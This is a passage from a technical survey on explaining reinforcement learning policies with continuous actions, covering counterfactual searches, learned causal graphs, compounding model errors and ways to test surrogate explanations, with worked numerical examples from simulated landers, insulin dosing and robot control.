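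If the inputs and actions are discrete, a computer can find the nearest counterfactual states exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for a simulated taxi that fetches and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 combinations. The distance between two states is the number of squares between the two taxi positions, plus 1 if the passenger's location differs and 1 if the destination differs. The search works as follows:

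1. Start from the state in question and note the policy's action there.
2. Query the policy in every state at distance 1.
3. If the action is the same, add that state to the "robustness region" and query its neighbours too.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
5. Continue until no states are left to query, and keep the counterfactuals closest to the start.

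The search queries the policy itself instead of a surrogate, so the answer has no approximation error. When the taxi is on the passenger's square, the trained policy picks the passenger up. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger elsewhere changes the action, as it should. In another state, the trained policy sends the taxi south towards the passenger, and the region has 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly sent the taxi north from the same state, and every one-step change to that state altered its action.

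A large region is not always a good sign, so the reader has to know the task to judge which size is appropriate. At the pickup, the untrained policy drove into a wall, and its region had nine states. Training reduced the region to three because picking up a passenger is right on only one square.

### What a smallest change means for torques

Two steps of this search have no equivalent for the half-cheetah. Querying the neighbours requires a smallest possible change, but joint angles are continuous and have none. Adding a state to the region requires two actions to be equal, which almost never happens when each action consists of six continuous torques. Practically every altered state would therefore count as a counterfactual, however small the change, so there would be no nearest one.

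Dividing each continuous measurement into bins defines a smallest possible change, but the bin width is arbitrary, and narrow bins make the search very large. With ten bins per measurement, a half-cheetah state has 34 neighbours, one up and one down for each of the 17 inputs. With 100 bins, moving the width of one of those original bins takes ten steps, and about 950 million states are within ten steps.

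For the actions, the usual solution is a threshold. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, count a continuous action as changed only if it differs from the original by more than a chosen δ. To find a counterfactual, they minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(M(\tilde\sigma) - \tilde a\big)^2 + \text{dist}(\sigma, \tilde\sigma)$$

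where σ is the original state, σ̃ the altered one, ã the action the user asks about, and M a surrogate of the policy. λ sets how much reaching that action counts compared with keeping the change small.

Samadi and colleagues need the surrogate because their policies take images as input, and changing pixels directly tends to produce invisible noise that changes the network's output. An earlier method, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), generates new game images in which the agent would choose a specified move, but Samadi and colleagues found that it could draw two paddles for one Pong player. They therefore search over the positions and speeds of the vehicles, redraw the image, and check that the original policy also changes its action. For their driving policies, between 61% and 97% of the candidates passed this check.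 Lowering λ gave smaller changes but reduced the share that passed, in one case from 97% to 22%.

All of these experiments used short lists of actions, so they don't test the threshold. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes the field for applying counterfactuals only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

If the threshold δ is small, a counterfactual state adds little to a gradient. Suppose a torque rises by 3 per unit of body pitch and by 4 per unit of pitching rate, and δ is 0.5. With straight-line distance, the smallest sufficient change is 0.06 in the pitch and 0.08 in the rate, which has the same proportions as the gradient. With the sum of absolute changes, which STACHE uses for numerical inputs, the smallest sufficient change is 0.125 in the rate alone. The pitch still affects the torque, and is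 missing from the second answer only because distance is defined differently.

It is often better to ask when a torque would change sign, because pushing forwards and pushing backwards are physically different. The answer may still describe a state that is impossible for the robot, since Elashkin and Grumberg point out that altered states need not be reachable.

### Choosing the alternative actions

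Changing an agent's actions avoids impossible states, because a simulator can compute what follows from each one. Choosing which actions to try is difficult, since nobody can test every torque. The choice matters more over several steps, because small changes add up. Saulières counts only six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative sequence of actions.

One solution is to let the user choose. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, explain a policy that sets the voltages of two pumps to control the water levels in four connected tanks. A user can ask what would have happened at a fixed voltage of 2.5, with more conservative behaviour, or with a simple on-off controller. A language model translates the question into commands, and a simulator runs them. For "more conservative", the program smooths the original commands:

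$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

With α = 0.3, a jump from 2 to 4 volts becomes a gradual rise to 2.6, then 3.02, and so on. In one test, Kim and colleagues asked why the policy first let a water level move away from its target. Simulating the opposite behaviour showed that it would have reduced this problem in one tank but worsened it in another, making overall control poorer. This answer is useful because it shows what the puzzling action achieved. But the user has to think of the right alternative to test, and the researchers leave searching for one that produces a desired outcome to future work.

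*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) searches for the alternative actions that would have led to the best outcome. It analyses hospital records of patients with sepsis, where the state is continuous but doctors' treatments fall into 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. If an alternative may change the treatment at up to 3 of 12 time steps, there are about three million possibilities. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but a guided search typically examined only a few thousand paths.

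Their method also keeps each patient's luck fixed. If a patient responded to a dose better than the model predicted, the replay with another dose keeps that luck. Otherwise, an alternative could look better only because the simulated patient was luckier. The median improvement in the severity score was only 5%, but it was at least 15% for 176 of about 16,000 patients. The researchers suggest that experts review those cases. The improvements are estimates from a learned model of the patients, so they are reasons to investigate but don't prove that the treatment was wrong.

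Limiting the number of changes is not enough for torques, because each changed step still has infinitely many alternatives. *ACTER* therefore also measures the average absolute difference between the old and new actions. It uses an evolutionary search to find action sequences that avoid a failure with few, small and recent changes, and gives priority to those that would also work under other random events. In a highway simulation, it found a way to avoid 89% of 247 crashes. Changing only the action at the moment HIGHLIGHTS ranked most critical avoided 23%.

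Gajcin and Dusparic describe *ACTER* as suitable for continuous actions, but the evidence is weak because the driver had only five actions and the policy in the other task, watering a tomato plant, came from an algorithm that chooses from a list of actions. The plant results also show why robustness matters. *ACTER* found an alternative for each of the 62 dead plants, but the reported probability that these alternatives would work in other weather was zero.

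*Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh et al., 2023) changes the policy instead of the actions in a single run. The method looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen return, with the size of the change measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One simulated two-legged walker knelt on its right leg. With a higher target return, it walked upright and faster, and with a lower one, its kneeling got worse. This suggests that the kneeling was limiting the walker's performance.

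The changed policy may not be the closest one. To reach distant targets, the method regularly replaces the policy it measures change from with the latest version, so the total change can grow. *BXRL* (2026) adds that several equally small changes may exist and that different starting points can lead to different ones. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to a common form of ordinary training when the target is the highest possible return.

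### Searching for better insulin doses

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, combine a search over action sequences with truly continuous actions. Given a recorded run, they look for a sequence that starts in the same state, earns a higher return and stays as close as possible to the recorded actions. Their distance is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|b_t - a_t|}{\delta + |a_t|}$$

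where a_t is the recorded action at step t, b_t is its replacement, T is the number of steps, and δ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distance is therefore roughly the sum of the percentage changes.

The main example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy sets an insulin dose every three minutes. The reward is highest when blood glucose is in a healthy range. Over one recorded hour, the return was 12.8. The best alternative had a return of 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. That distance could mean that each of the 20 doses differed by about 6%, or that one dose more than doubled and the others stayed the same.

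Requiring a higher return at the smallest distance is hard to turn into a training goal, so Dong, Zhang and Feng maximise a compromise:

$$G(\tau') - \lambda D$$

G(τ′) is the return of the new run, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The diabetes experiments used λ = 1, which gives the alternative in the example a score of 13.7 − 1.13 = 12.57. The recorded doses score 12.8 because they have no distance penalty. The alternative would score higher only if λ were below about 0.8. A high λ can therefore rule out real improvements, while a low λ allows larger changes than necessary.

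The method doesn't search separately for each run. It trains one new policy for a whole set of recorded runs, using a modified version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions:

1. Pick a recorded run and put the simulator in its first state.
2. Let the new policy act for the same number of steps, with some random noise so that it tries different actions.
3. Compute the distance between the new and recorded actions, and subtract λ times this distance from the last step's reward.
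4. Use the stored steps to train two Q-networks. Each learns to predict the reward plus the lower of their two estimates for the next state, which counteracts overestimates.
5. Adjust the policy, less often than the Q-networks, towards actions with higher Q-values.

The penalty is applied only at the end, so the training signal doesn't show which action was too different. Dong acknowledges this limitation, especially for long runs, in *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025). Since the distance is a sum over steps, the penalty could probably be applied to each change when it happens. The new policy would then also need the recorded action as an input. In the published version, its only input is the current state, so it can't stay close to two recorded runs that take different actions in similar states.

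Another version fixes the actions in some states. For example, a doctor might insist on a dose of 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The simulator then applies this rule automatically until glucose leaves that range, and the new policy learns only what to do in the remaining states. This makes the alternatives more realistic, because some actions in a real system can't be changed.

### How often the search succeeds

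The researchers tested the method on the diabetes simulator and on a lunar lander with two continuous commands, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. They cut the recorded runs into segments of 20 steps, gave each method several attempts per segment, and counted a success if any attempt earned more reward than the recorded segment. The baseline reran the original policy from the same starting state.

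| Segments with a better sequence | Original policy again | New policy | New policy, original policy in restricted states | New policy, constant action in restricted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, one patient | 44% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Diabetes, several patients | 39% | 44% | 40% | 48% |
| Lander, one gravity setting | 61% | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| Lander, several gravity settings | 50% | 82% | 54% | 42% |

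The new policy beat the baseline in all four settings, but the test sets were small. Each lander test used 12 segments, so the difference between 81% and 61% is two or three segments. The diabetes tests used 18 segments, and the difference for one patient is fewer than two segments. The percentages are averages over seven training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but doesn't make the segments more representative. The result is clearest for the lander with several gravity settings, where the new policy succeeded on about four more segments.

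The baseline's 61% suggests that many of the lander segments were easy to improve. The original policy had trained for only 3,000 steps in that setting, so it was probably far from optimal. A well-trained controller would leave less room for improvement, and these results don't show whether the method could find the improvements that remain.

The method also lets chance vary between attempts, whereas Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez hold it fixed. If the environment is random, one of several attempts may earn more by chance, even if its actions would usually do no better.

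A success also doesn't mean that the change was small. The researchers therefore compared the new policy's gain and distance with the baseline's. If its gain was 1.5 times as large, for example, the new policy had an advantage only if its distance was less than 1.5 times as large. It had an advantage in 67% of the segments they could compare for one patient and 86% for several patients. For the lander, the figure was 94% with several gravity settings but only 38% with one. With one gravity setting, many of the extra successes probably came from larger departures from the recorded actions.

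The 31% for the lander with constant actions is probably due more to the restriction than to the search. Both commands were zero whenever the lander's sideways speed was small, which is when a pilot might most want to use the main engine to slow the descent. For such segments, there may be no better sequence that obeys the restriction.

Segment length also matters. Insulin keeps working long after the injection, as Dong, Zhang and Feng note, but the return covers only one hour. An extra dose near the end of a segment could cause dangerously low glucose later without reducing the return. Longer segments would include that drop, but they would make the search harder and delay the penalty even further.

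### Small commands and large distances

Dividing by the size of the original action makes changes to small commands count far more than equal changes to large ones. Suppose a throttle command can lie between −1 and 1, and δ is 0.001. Raising the command from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the distance, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 100, about 800 times as much. With δ = 0.01, the second change would add only 10, so the distance depends heavily on δ when the original command is zero.

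The distance measure could steer the search away from the best explanation. If a lander crashed because its engine was off, the natural advice is to turn the engine on a little earlier. But the distance penalises this change most, so the search may alter many larger commands instead.

Percentage changes make more sense for insulin doses than for torques. Doses are never negative, and an extra 0.1 units matters more on top of a small dose than a large one. Torques can be positive or negative, with zero in the middle of their range. Reversing a torque of 0.5 and reversing one of 0.05 both count as a relative change of about 2, although the first is a large change and the second may be barely noticeable.

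For actions with several commands, Dong, Zhang and Feng replace the absolute values with norms, which measure the overall size of a list of numbers. If one norm covers all of the half-cheetah's torques together, a single torque near zero no longer causes a problem, but a large torque on one joint makes changes to the others look small. Commands with different units, such as a ship's thruster force and angle, need rescaling before they can sensibly be combined in one norm.

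A simple remedy is to divide each change by the command's full range, or by how much the command normally varies in the recorded runs. Both throttle changes above would then count equally. The best scale still depends on the purpose, since an engineer may care more about energy or wear than about the numbers sent to the motor. Repeating the search with two or three distance measures would therefore be a sensible way to check whether it returns the same changes.

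None of these distances makes the result short, because the new policy will usually change every action slightly. A 20-step segment then gives 20 new doses, and a single six-step stride of the half-cheetah gives 36 new torques. It would help to add a penalty for the number of changed actions, as in *ACTER*, and to count any change below a set tolerance as zero.

### Better actions are not reasons

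The method needs a simulator that can be set to the exact starting state of each run. For a real patient, the three numbers that the policy observes (glucose, its rate of change and carbohydrate intake) are not enough to determine that state, because they don't include insulin still active in the body. Without a simulator, the analyst would have to rely on a learned model, perhaps one with an explicit causal graph, and the model's errors could make a harmful alternative look good.

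The search also produces another neural network, which is no easier to interpret than the original. People see only the action sequences it generates. These can show a clinician that slightly different doses would have kept glucose in range, and so help find the original policy's mistakes. If the search finds nothing better, the original actions may have been nearly optimal, or the search may have failed.

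Even a clear improvement doesn't explain why the original policy chose the worse dose. The policy might have ignored the carbohydrate intake or learned from too few examples of meals, and the better sequence would be consistent with either cause. If the original agent has a Q-function, the analyst can compare its estimates for the two doses in the same state. A higher estimate for the worse dose would suggest that the Q-function predicted the return incorrectly, whereas a higher estimate for the better dose would suggest that training had not yet adjusted the policy to match the Q-function.

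## Learning a model of causes and consequences

Searching for better actions requires a simulator, and the resulting list of commands doesn't explain how they changed the outcome. A learned model of the environment can help with both problems. It is fitted to recorded steps and predicts the next state from the current state and action. The analyst runs the model once with a command and once with an alternative, then compares the predictions to find out what the command led to. The model also gives predictions for states between the recorded ones, so nobody has to list the possible states.

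An ordinary neural network explains the environment poorly because every input feeds into every output. It may predict that a lander will crash without showing how the throttle contributed. Researchers have therefore combined learned models with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second when all other causes are held fixed.

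### Three variables of a lander

Suppose a lander has a throttle m between 0 and 1, a vertical velocity v in metres per step, and a height h in metres. An invented but plausible set of equations is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.3\,m_t - 0.1, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + v_t$$

The graph is throttle → velocity → height. There is no arrow from throttle to height, so the engine can change the height only by changing the velocity. If the throttle is 0.5 instead of 0 for one step and the later commands stay the same, the velocity is 0.15 higher from the next step on. The height first differs one step after that, and ten steps after the command the lander is 1.35 metres higher. If the policy would change the later commands in response to the extra height, the analyst has to run the policy together with the model.

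The size of such a graph depends on the number of variables, not on how many values each can take. The half-cheetah has 23 current variables (17 measurements and six torques) and 17 next measurements, so its graph has at most 391 arrows, compared with 10¹⁷ state cells. But like a search for better actions, the graph shows what actions do and doesn't show how the policy chooses them.

### An expert's graph and a list of actions

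*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the action influence model, a causal graph in which each arrow belongs to a particular action. An expert draws the arrows, and the equations are fitted by regression on recorded steps. The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with nine state variables and four actions.

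To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and includes only the first and last links of the chain. When a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings. The program gets this answer by comparing the one depot the agent has with the three it would have in the situation where building barracks made sense.

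In a study with 120 people, participants who saw these explanations scored an average of 10.9 out of 16 when predicting the agent's next moves, compared with 8.5 for those who saw only videos of the game. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, because each such answer earned half marks. The explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

The method needs a separate equation for each variable under each action that affects it. With a million binned actions and 17 measurements, the half-cheetah could need up to 17 million equations, most without any data. Madumal and colleagues also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model could not handle accurately.

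### Learning the arrows from data

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need for both the expert's graph and the list of actions. Their method draws an arrow from a current variable u_i to an outcome v_j if

$$u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

This means that u_i still helps to predict v_j when all the other current variables, u₋ᵢ, are known. The condition matters because the policy creates correlations. If a policy fires the lander's engine only near the ground, low heights tend to precede increases in velocity. But among steps with the same throttle and velocity, height doesn't affect the next velocity, so the test correctly gives no arrow from height to velocity.

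The test also needs actions to vary within the same state. A deterministic policy always uses the same throttle in the same state, so once the state is known, the throttle adds no information and its arrows disappear. Adding noise to the actions avoids this. Yu and colleagues did so when they recorded 150,000 steps of a trained lander policy with seven state variables and two continuous commands. The ten outcomes were the next values of the seven state variables, fuel use, crashing and coming to rest. Pairing each outcome with each of the nine current variables gave 90 pairs to test.

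A neural network then learns to predict each outcome from the variables that have arrows to it. The network gives state variable i the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big(k_i \cdot q(a)\big)}{1 + \sum_l \exp\big(k_l \cdot q(a)\big)}$$

where k_i is a list of learned numbers for that variable and q(a) is a list computed from the action. The 1 in the denominator gives the action its own share. Since q(a) can be computed for any torque or throttle, one network replaces the separate equations for different actions. To keep the explanation short, the method hides arrows whose weight is below a threshold for the action in question. The weight doesn't measure the size of an effect, however, because the network multiplies it by another learned quantity. A hidden arrow could therefore still matter.

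For the lander, a four-step chain shows that the engine commands change the velocities, which in turn change the tilt and the distance to the target. This is correct, but an engineer would have expected it. The chain covers only two of the rewards because including all of them made the chains complicated.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on an artificial system with five state variables and known causes. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for attention weights without a causal graph. The system's equations contain 26 true dependencies among the 100 combinations of state variable, outcome and action, so if the score counts all 100, a graph with no dependencies would already get 74%. The system had a single action with four options, so the test doesn't show how well the method recovers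 the effects of continuous actions.

Attention weights alone are not enough to identify causes, as a StarCraft example shows. Without the causal graph, the network gave game time a weight of 0.78 as a cause of the number of supply depots, because the agent always built more of them as the game went on. Using the graph removed this false link.

Missing arrows are harder to interpret. The lander's graph had no arrows leading to "coming to rest", and Yu and colleagues took this to mean that resting was not an important consideration for the policy. But they also noted that the data contained too few chances to find its causes, which is enough to explain the missing arrows. In StarCraft, the graph lacked an arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money. They attributed this gap to the agent's limited exploration.

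### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, use features chosen by experts, a form of abstraction, and look for causal links among them. In the strategy game MicroRTS, the features are counts such as the number of the enemy's barracks. The method works as follows:

1. Run the trained agents, compute the features at each step, and keep the steps at which they change.
2. For each ordered pair of features, fit a model that predicts the change in the second from the first and all the others. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, known as BART (Bayesian additive regression trees).
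3. Use the model to estimate the effect of raising the first feature from its average to one standard deviation above it.
4. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

In symbols, the effect of feature j on feature i is

$$\tau_{ji} = f(\kappa_j = 1,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}}) - f(\kappa_j = 0,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}})$$

where f is the fitted model and κ stands for the standardised features. The rule keeps the arrow if the 2.5th percentile of τ is positive or the 97.5th is negative.

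This rule can drop real effects that change direction. A lander's main engine pushes it left when it leans left and right when it leans right. Across all recorded states, the throttle's effect on sideways velocity is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the graph would have no arrow from throttle to sideways velocity. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar effects and testing each group separately. They also build a local graph for each state, which could include the arrow because it uses only the effects in that state.

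The threshold also affects which arrows the graph includes. Moving from a 90% to a 95% interval removed five arrows from the MicroRTS graph, including one from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units in this game. Moving to 99% removed three more, including both arrows of a trade-off between the agent's heavy and ranged units. One of the experts in the user study had at first mistaken these two arrows for a contradiction.

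### What the two cost formulas count

Zhang and colleagues give the complexity of their method as O(n²) for n features, and the worst-case complexity of methods based on independence tests as O(n^(k+2)), where k is the largest number of neighbours that any feature has in the true graph. With 14 features and k = 3, the formulas give 196 and about 538,000, but the units differ. The first is in fits of a whole BART model to the recorded data, and the second is in independence tests, each with one particular set of other features held fixed. The second exponent is large because the search may have to try many such sets for each pair of features.

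Each BART model also takes longer to fit when there are more features, since all of them are inputs. The total time therefore grows faster than n², although the number of models doesn't. The measured difference in running time was smaller than the formulas suggest. With 14 features, CausalXRL took 0.5 seconds, while PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests, took 20.9 and 7.4 seconds.

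The worst case doesn't apply to Yu and colleagues' rule, because the rule tests each pair only once, with all other variables held fixed. They put the total computation at O(n³N log N) for N recorded steps. CausalXRL may still be faster, but the experiments didn't include Yu and colleagues' method.

### Results on 4 to 14 features

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs match the agents' behaviour by including the action as a node and predicting it from its direct causes. They compared the predictions with those of a linear model and a plain decision tree.

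| | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time for PC | Time for CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Pong for two agents | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS, reduced version | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 0.5 s |

The decision tree did better on the smallest task, and CausalXRL did better on the other three. Some of CausalXRL's lead may come from its BART models, which combine many trees, rather than from the causal graph. A fairer baseline would be a BART model that predicts the action from all the features. The test also left out states where the local graph showed no cause for the action, so the results don't cover decisions the method could not explain.

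In a small study, eight experienced strategy game players each predicted what would happen next in two situations, one with a local causal graph and the other with SHAP scores and access to earlier states. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right with the SHAP scores and earlier states. If the two aids were equally good, the four players whose results differed would still all do better with the same aid one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but weak. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

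None of the tests involved a robot with many joints, and the paper acknowledges that finding and displaying the graph is still difficult with hundreds of variables. A graph for the humanoid, which has 348 measurements and 17 torques, would require about 133,000 BART models.

Readability may be the bigger problem for robots. In a strategy game, most variables don't directly affect most others, so the graph has few arrows. A robot's limbs are connected, so a torque at one joint of the half-cheetah immediately accelerates the torso and the other limbs. A correct graph would therefore contain a large share of the 391 possible arrows and explain little. The analyst would have to keep only the strongest arrows or choose broader features, such as forward speed and ground contact.

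### False arrows from missing variables

All these methods can draw false arrows if the data leave out a variable that affects two others. Suppose the lander's policy fires the engine at full throttle below ten metres and switches it off above that height, but the log doesn't include the throttle. The velocity then rises by 0.2 per step below ten metres and falls by 0.1 above. Both independence tests and tree models would produce an arrow from height to velocity.

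The model's prediction error could be low despite the mistake, because the pattern holds as long as this policy controls the lander. But if the engine fails at five metres, the model still predicts that the descent will slow. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that several models of an environment can fit the same observations and still disagree about which decisions are best.

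A robot's log may well omit the weight the robot carries. A heavy load reduces both its speed and its acceleration, so without a record of the load, speed could appear to affect acceleration more than it does. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time as a feature for MicroRTS because events at the same stage of a game can otherwise seem to cause each other.

Someone explaining a trained policy knows exactly what the policy observes, unlike someone studying, for example, doctors' decisions. If the log contains all of the policy's inputs and the policy has no memory, a hidden load can influence the commands only through those inputs. If the commands also include some random noise, the hidden load does not bias the estimates of their effects, but it can still bias the estimated arrows between state variables.

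### Disturbing the actions on purpose

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build their whole method on random changes to continuous actions. They add a small random shift to the policy's commands, repeat the same shifts in many episodes to average out chance, and record the return. Instead of a graph with many nodes, they learn a single summary variable Z that accounts for the changes in return:

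$$Z = \sum_j \sum_t g_{j,t}(x_{j,t})$$

Here x_{j,t} is the value of state or action variable j at step t, and g_{j,t} is a learned curve. A heat map for each variable shows which values, at which times, are associated with high or low returns. A second set of maps shows which shifts in the commands would raise the return.

The maps showed that one pendulum policy did better when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. A simpler version of the method, which used straight lines instead of curves, did not reveal this. Another policy let the pendulum tip over from the upright position, always in the same direction, and the maps correctly indicated that more torque in the opposite direction would help.

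The larger test used a simulated table-tennis arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles, each with its own continuous command. The maps linked high returns to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived, and low returns to swinging forward too early. They also showed that balls towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls supported this finding.

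This is stronger evidence for continuous control than the lander chain, but it needs a lot of data. Kekić and colleagues used 100,000 sets of shifts with 100 episodes each, which took 3,400 processor hours for the table-tennis arm. At five seconds per ball, collecting this data on a real robot would take about 19 months. The sum also treats every variable and time step separately, so it can't represent that an early swing is bad only for slow balls.

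### Using the agent's own world model

Some agents learn a model of their environment, called a world model, during training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that runs backwards in time. A user names the action they expected, the world model predicts where it would have led, and the reverse model generates an image of the situation that should have come before that outcome. The user can compare this image with the real situation to see what was missing or out of place.

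In one study, 70 people tried to find out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a grid-world game. The cause was that someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants who saw the generated images found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who did not. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

The agents were deliberately inflexible and had trained on one fixed layout, which probably made the expected situation easy to generate. Singh and colleagues warn that the reverse model is less reliable for situations unlike those in training. The procedure never runs the policy on the generated image, so it doesn't confirm that the agent would have chosen the expected action there. For a robot with continuous torques, many different postures could lead to the same next state, and a single image would show only one of them.

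*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a case study with a weaker test. A causal model's importance scores varied 82% less across similar states than random scores did. Almost any method that gives similar scores to similar states would pass this test, even if its scores were wrong.

### How prediction errors grow

A model that predicts one step well may be useless for predicting a whole episode, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose every step adds an error of at most ε, and the environment multiplies existing errors by at most L per step. After H steps, the error is at most

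$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

For large H and L above 1, this is the growth rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives. If a measurement has a range of 1 and the one-step error is 0.01, the bounds are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
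| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

Old errors fade when L = 0.9, and the total never exceeds 0.1. With L = 1.1, the bound passes half the measurement's range within 20 steps and is too large to be useful after 50.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks to predict simple systems whose stability they could set. The prediction error soon levelled off in stable systems, but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. They also tested a pole on a cart, a four-rotor drone and a robot arm, and concluded that the system's dynamics affected the error more than the choice of model did.

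These tests used commands fixed in advance, but investigators explaining a policy usually let it respond to the predicted states. A good policy corrects small deviations, which can keep the prediction close to reality even for a robot that would fall over without control. These corrections help least in cases investigators often care about, where the alternative action makes the robot stumble and small differences determine whether it recovers.

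Yu and colleagues present causal chains that cover four steps, which for the half-cheetah would be a fifth of a second, or about two thirds of a stride. To explain what really happened, the analyst can use the recorded states instead of a long prediction. For alternative actions, a simulator is the better source of numbers if one exists, and the learned graph can show which variables carried the effect. Without a simulator, the analyst can train several models on the same data and stop the prediction where they start to disagree. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models trained on the same log can share the same false causal link.

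## Testing an explanation and comparing the methods

A causal graph, a rule set or a list of attribution scores can look convincing and still misdescribe the policy. An analyst can test it in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Record the policy in fresh episodes and compare the surrogate's actions with the policy's own.
2. Let the surrogate control the robot and compare the returns.
3. Alter the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as important, then alter equally many others, and check that altering the important ones has the larger effect.
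4. Change the state slightly and check that the explanation changes only slightly too.
5. Ask people to predict what the robot will do, some with the explanation and some without it.

Attribution scores and lists of critical moments don't output actions, so testing them starts at step 3.

### Action error and return

If the policy picks from a list of moves, the analyst can count the states in which the surrogate picks the same one. Torques almost never match exactly, so a better measure for joint j is

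$$E_j = \frac{\sum_s \big(\hat a_j(s) - a_j(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(a_j(s) - \bar a_j\big)^2}$$

where a_j(s) is the policy's torque in state s, â_j(s) is the surrogate's, and ā_j is the policy's average torque. E_j is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a surrogate that always outputs the average.

A surrogate with a lower error can still control the robot worse. Suppose a robot's lean x changes by

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + a_t$$

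so it grows by 20% per step if the controller does nothing. The original policy's action is −0.4x, which shrinks the lean by 20% per step. Small random pushes keep the lean at about 0.05 to one side or the other. The robot earns 1 per step and falls if the lean exceeds 1.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Always 0 | −0.4x + 0.05 |
| Average error on visited states | 0.02 | 0.05 |
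| E | 1 | 6.25 |
| From a lean of 0.05, without further pushes | Falls after 17 steps | Settles at a lean of 0.25 |
| Return over 1,000 steps | About 17 | 1,000 |

Surrogate A scores better on both error measures because the policy's corrections are tiny in the states it visits. But the robot needs those corrections to stay upright, and A makes none of them, while B makes them all and adds a constant error that only shifts the robot's lean.

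Qian and colleagues measured a similar reversal on a lunar lander with four possible moves. A decision tree matched the policy's move in 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression, which computes a probability for each move, matched it in 73.0%. But the tree earned 45.6% of the policy's return, while the regression earned 198.4%. The regression lands better than the policy, so it must be doing something different, and its high return doesn't show that it explains the policy well.

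Ratios also fail when returns are negative. If a pendulum policy earns −150 and its surrogate earns −300, the ratio is 200%, although the surrogate is worse. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, avoid this by placing the surrogate on a scale from random actions to the original policy:

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\text{random})}{J(\pi) - J(\text{random})}$$

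If random actions earn −1,200, the surrogate scores 86%.

Equal returns don't prove equal behaviour, since two half-cheetahs could run equally fast with different strides. Comparing the runs themselves therefore helps, for example by measuring how long each phase of the stride lasts and how often the robot takes an extra bounce.

### Altering what the explanation marks as important

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven attribution methods using two kinds of disturbance. The masking test sets the k highest-scoring inputs to zero and counts how many of the policy's decisions stay the same. The noise test adds a little Gaussian noise to those inputs and measures

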